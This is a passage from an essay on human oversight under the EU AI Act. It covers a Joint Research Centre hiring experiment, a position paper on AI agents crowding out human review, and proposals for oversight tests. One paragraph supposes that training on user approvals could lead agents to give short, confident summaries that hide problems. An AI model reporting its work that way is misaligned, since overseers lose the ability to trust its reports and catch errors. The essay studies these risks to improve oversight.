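Regulating how organisations test their overseers would be more practical. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that harmonised standards, the technical specifications that help companies comply with the Act, refer to current research on automation bias. Such a standard could require seeded cases based on the tool's past errors, and both a catch rate and a false alarm rate. The postponement gives the people drafting standards time to add these requirements. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* argued for such tests while the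 Act was still a draft. In a policy brief on the draft, Walter (2023) wanted organisations to use human overseers only where there is proof that they prevent harm in the case at hand.

### Professionals overseeing a discriminatory AI

The Commission's Joint Research Centre has tested whether human oversight stops discrimination. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023.

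The "applicants" were 528 members of the public who had earlier done two tasks. In the first, they added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for job performance. In the second, they received a loan of 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and decided how much to give back. The researchers used the results to train AI models that predicted who would do well. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans.

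Each professional then chose between two applicants 12 times. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers randomly assigned 460 professionals to work without AI, 474 to see the fair AI's recommendations and 477 to see the generic AI's. They told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the AI in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased. Choosing at random would have produced about 50% agreement, so they hardly deferred to the AI. Most would have earned significantly more by always following it. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe their behaviour as algorithm aversion, not automation bias.

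Even this weak influence changed who got chosen. Without AI, the professionals favoured women over otherwise similar men. They showed no such preference with the fair AI, and they favoured men with the generic AI. For example, if an AI recommends the man in 1,000 choices between a man and a woman, and people follow it 55% of the time, they will choose 550 men and 450 women. The professionals' own preferences still affected their choices, and the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

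The result casts doubt on a law that relies on awareness. Participants knew that the generic AI took gender and nationality into account, but followed it as often as others followed the fair one. The experiment didn't test whether the warning helped, because no group used the generic AI without it. The incentives also rewarded performance, not fairness, and choosing who is best at sums is very different from hiring an employee. In interviews afterwards, however, 13 of the professionals gave reasons that could easily apply at work. They put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI.

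The EU Policy Lab (2025), the part of the Joint Research Centre that conducted the study, concludes that human oversight alone is "insufficient to prevent discrimination". The practical lesson for a bank is to compare outcomes across groups of applicants, because a reviewer who sees one application at a time can't notice a bias that appears only in the totals.

### Overseers without the means to oversee

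Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that the problem is worse with AI agents. Companies tell users to check an agent's work but rarely give them the means to do it. Users must pursue their own goals while judging a rapid stream of plans, commands and results, often without being able to find out why the agent did something. Article 14 addresses part of this complaint by making providers of high-risk systems responsible for designing them so that people can oversee them, but for most other agents the burden stays with the user.

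The paper's second argument is that "oversight degrades the overseer". It builds on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that automation takes away the practice people need to step in when it fails. Someone who only approves an agent's work gets less practice at doing it, becomes worse at spotting errors, and then depends on the agent more. This is plausible, but the evidence on skill loss is mixed, as the Polish and Norwegian colonoscopy studies show. This is a position paper and contains no new experiment.

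Mitchell and colleagues add that poor oversight could make future AI systems harder to oversee. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign of success and use it in training. If tired users approve whatever comes with a short, confident summary, training will favour such summaries over ones that reveal problems, making it even easier for the next users to approve without checking. Mitchell and colleagues suggest this feedback loop is possible but have not observed it.

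They propose six kinds of measure:

| Kind of measure | Examples |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Reviewers record their own view before seeing the AI's, or explain what an approval assumes |
| Decision design | Limits on what an agent may do alone, related actions grouped into one review, automatic checks of routine matters |
| Behavioural monitoring | Planted errors, audits of past decisions, records of whether review times or disagreements fall |
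| Training and exercises | Regular work without AI, practice in judging output, learning to notice one's own fatigue |
| Workload and scheduling | Enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, shared shifts |
| Role design | Qualified reviewers who gain nothing from approving and have no volume targets |

Developers would build in most of the friction and decision design, while employers would handle training, schedules and roles. Mitchell and colleagues want several measures used together, since breaks and planted errors still work when a reviewer's judgement is failing. Nobody has tested all the measures together, and some have limits. In the coin-flip trial, many analysts who had first stated their own view gave it up once the agent disagreed.

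Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring has drawbacks. It is a form of workplace surveillance, and people can game its measures. For example, a reviewer who knows the employer tracks review times can leave each page open longer. Fewer disagreements may also mean the agent has improved. Planted errors are harder to game and easier to interpret, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving reviewers who miss one a break, a change of task or retraining.

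They also reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while it works. That difference doesn't rule out adaptation, and some developers have adapted by having a second AI handle approvals. This removes the tiring task but doesn't restore anyone's skill.

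### Why keep a legal duty

Poor catch rates are a good reason not to rely on human review alone, but a weaker reason to oppose Article 14, because much of what it requires is useful even when reviewers miss most errors. If the nurse complains about her refusal, someone at the bank must be able to understand the score and reverse it. If an attacker tampers with the tool, someone must be able to stop it. Without a legal duty, a provider could save money by leaving these functions out.

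People can also contribute information that a system lacks. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, studied lending and found human judgement indispensable in ambiguous cases. That finding is qualitative, not a measured gain in accuracy, but the trial of American child protection teams supports the general point. *Human oversight as means to achieve fairness in the European AI Act governance* adds accountability and empathy to the reasons for oversight. An applicant may reasonably want to explain an unusual situation to a person who can act on it. EU data protection law already restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, so a bank could not simply remove its reviewers even if the AI Act allowed it.

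The strongest objection is that weak human oversight can do harm by making a dangerous system look safe and giving the organisation a junior employee to blame. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* summarises an alternative that researcher Ben Green has proposed, called institutional oversight. An institution would have to justify using an AI system, evaluate it, and submit it to democratic review and approval. This makes people who can reject the system altogether responsible for it, although a one-time approval can't catch a fault that appears later.

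The two approaches are compatible. Before using the credit-scoring tool, and every year afterwards, the bank could be required to show that its officers catch planted errors without refusing too many sound recommendations. If the officers failed the test, another awareness course would not be enough, and the bank would have to change the tool, the workload or the kinds of loan the tool assesses.
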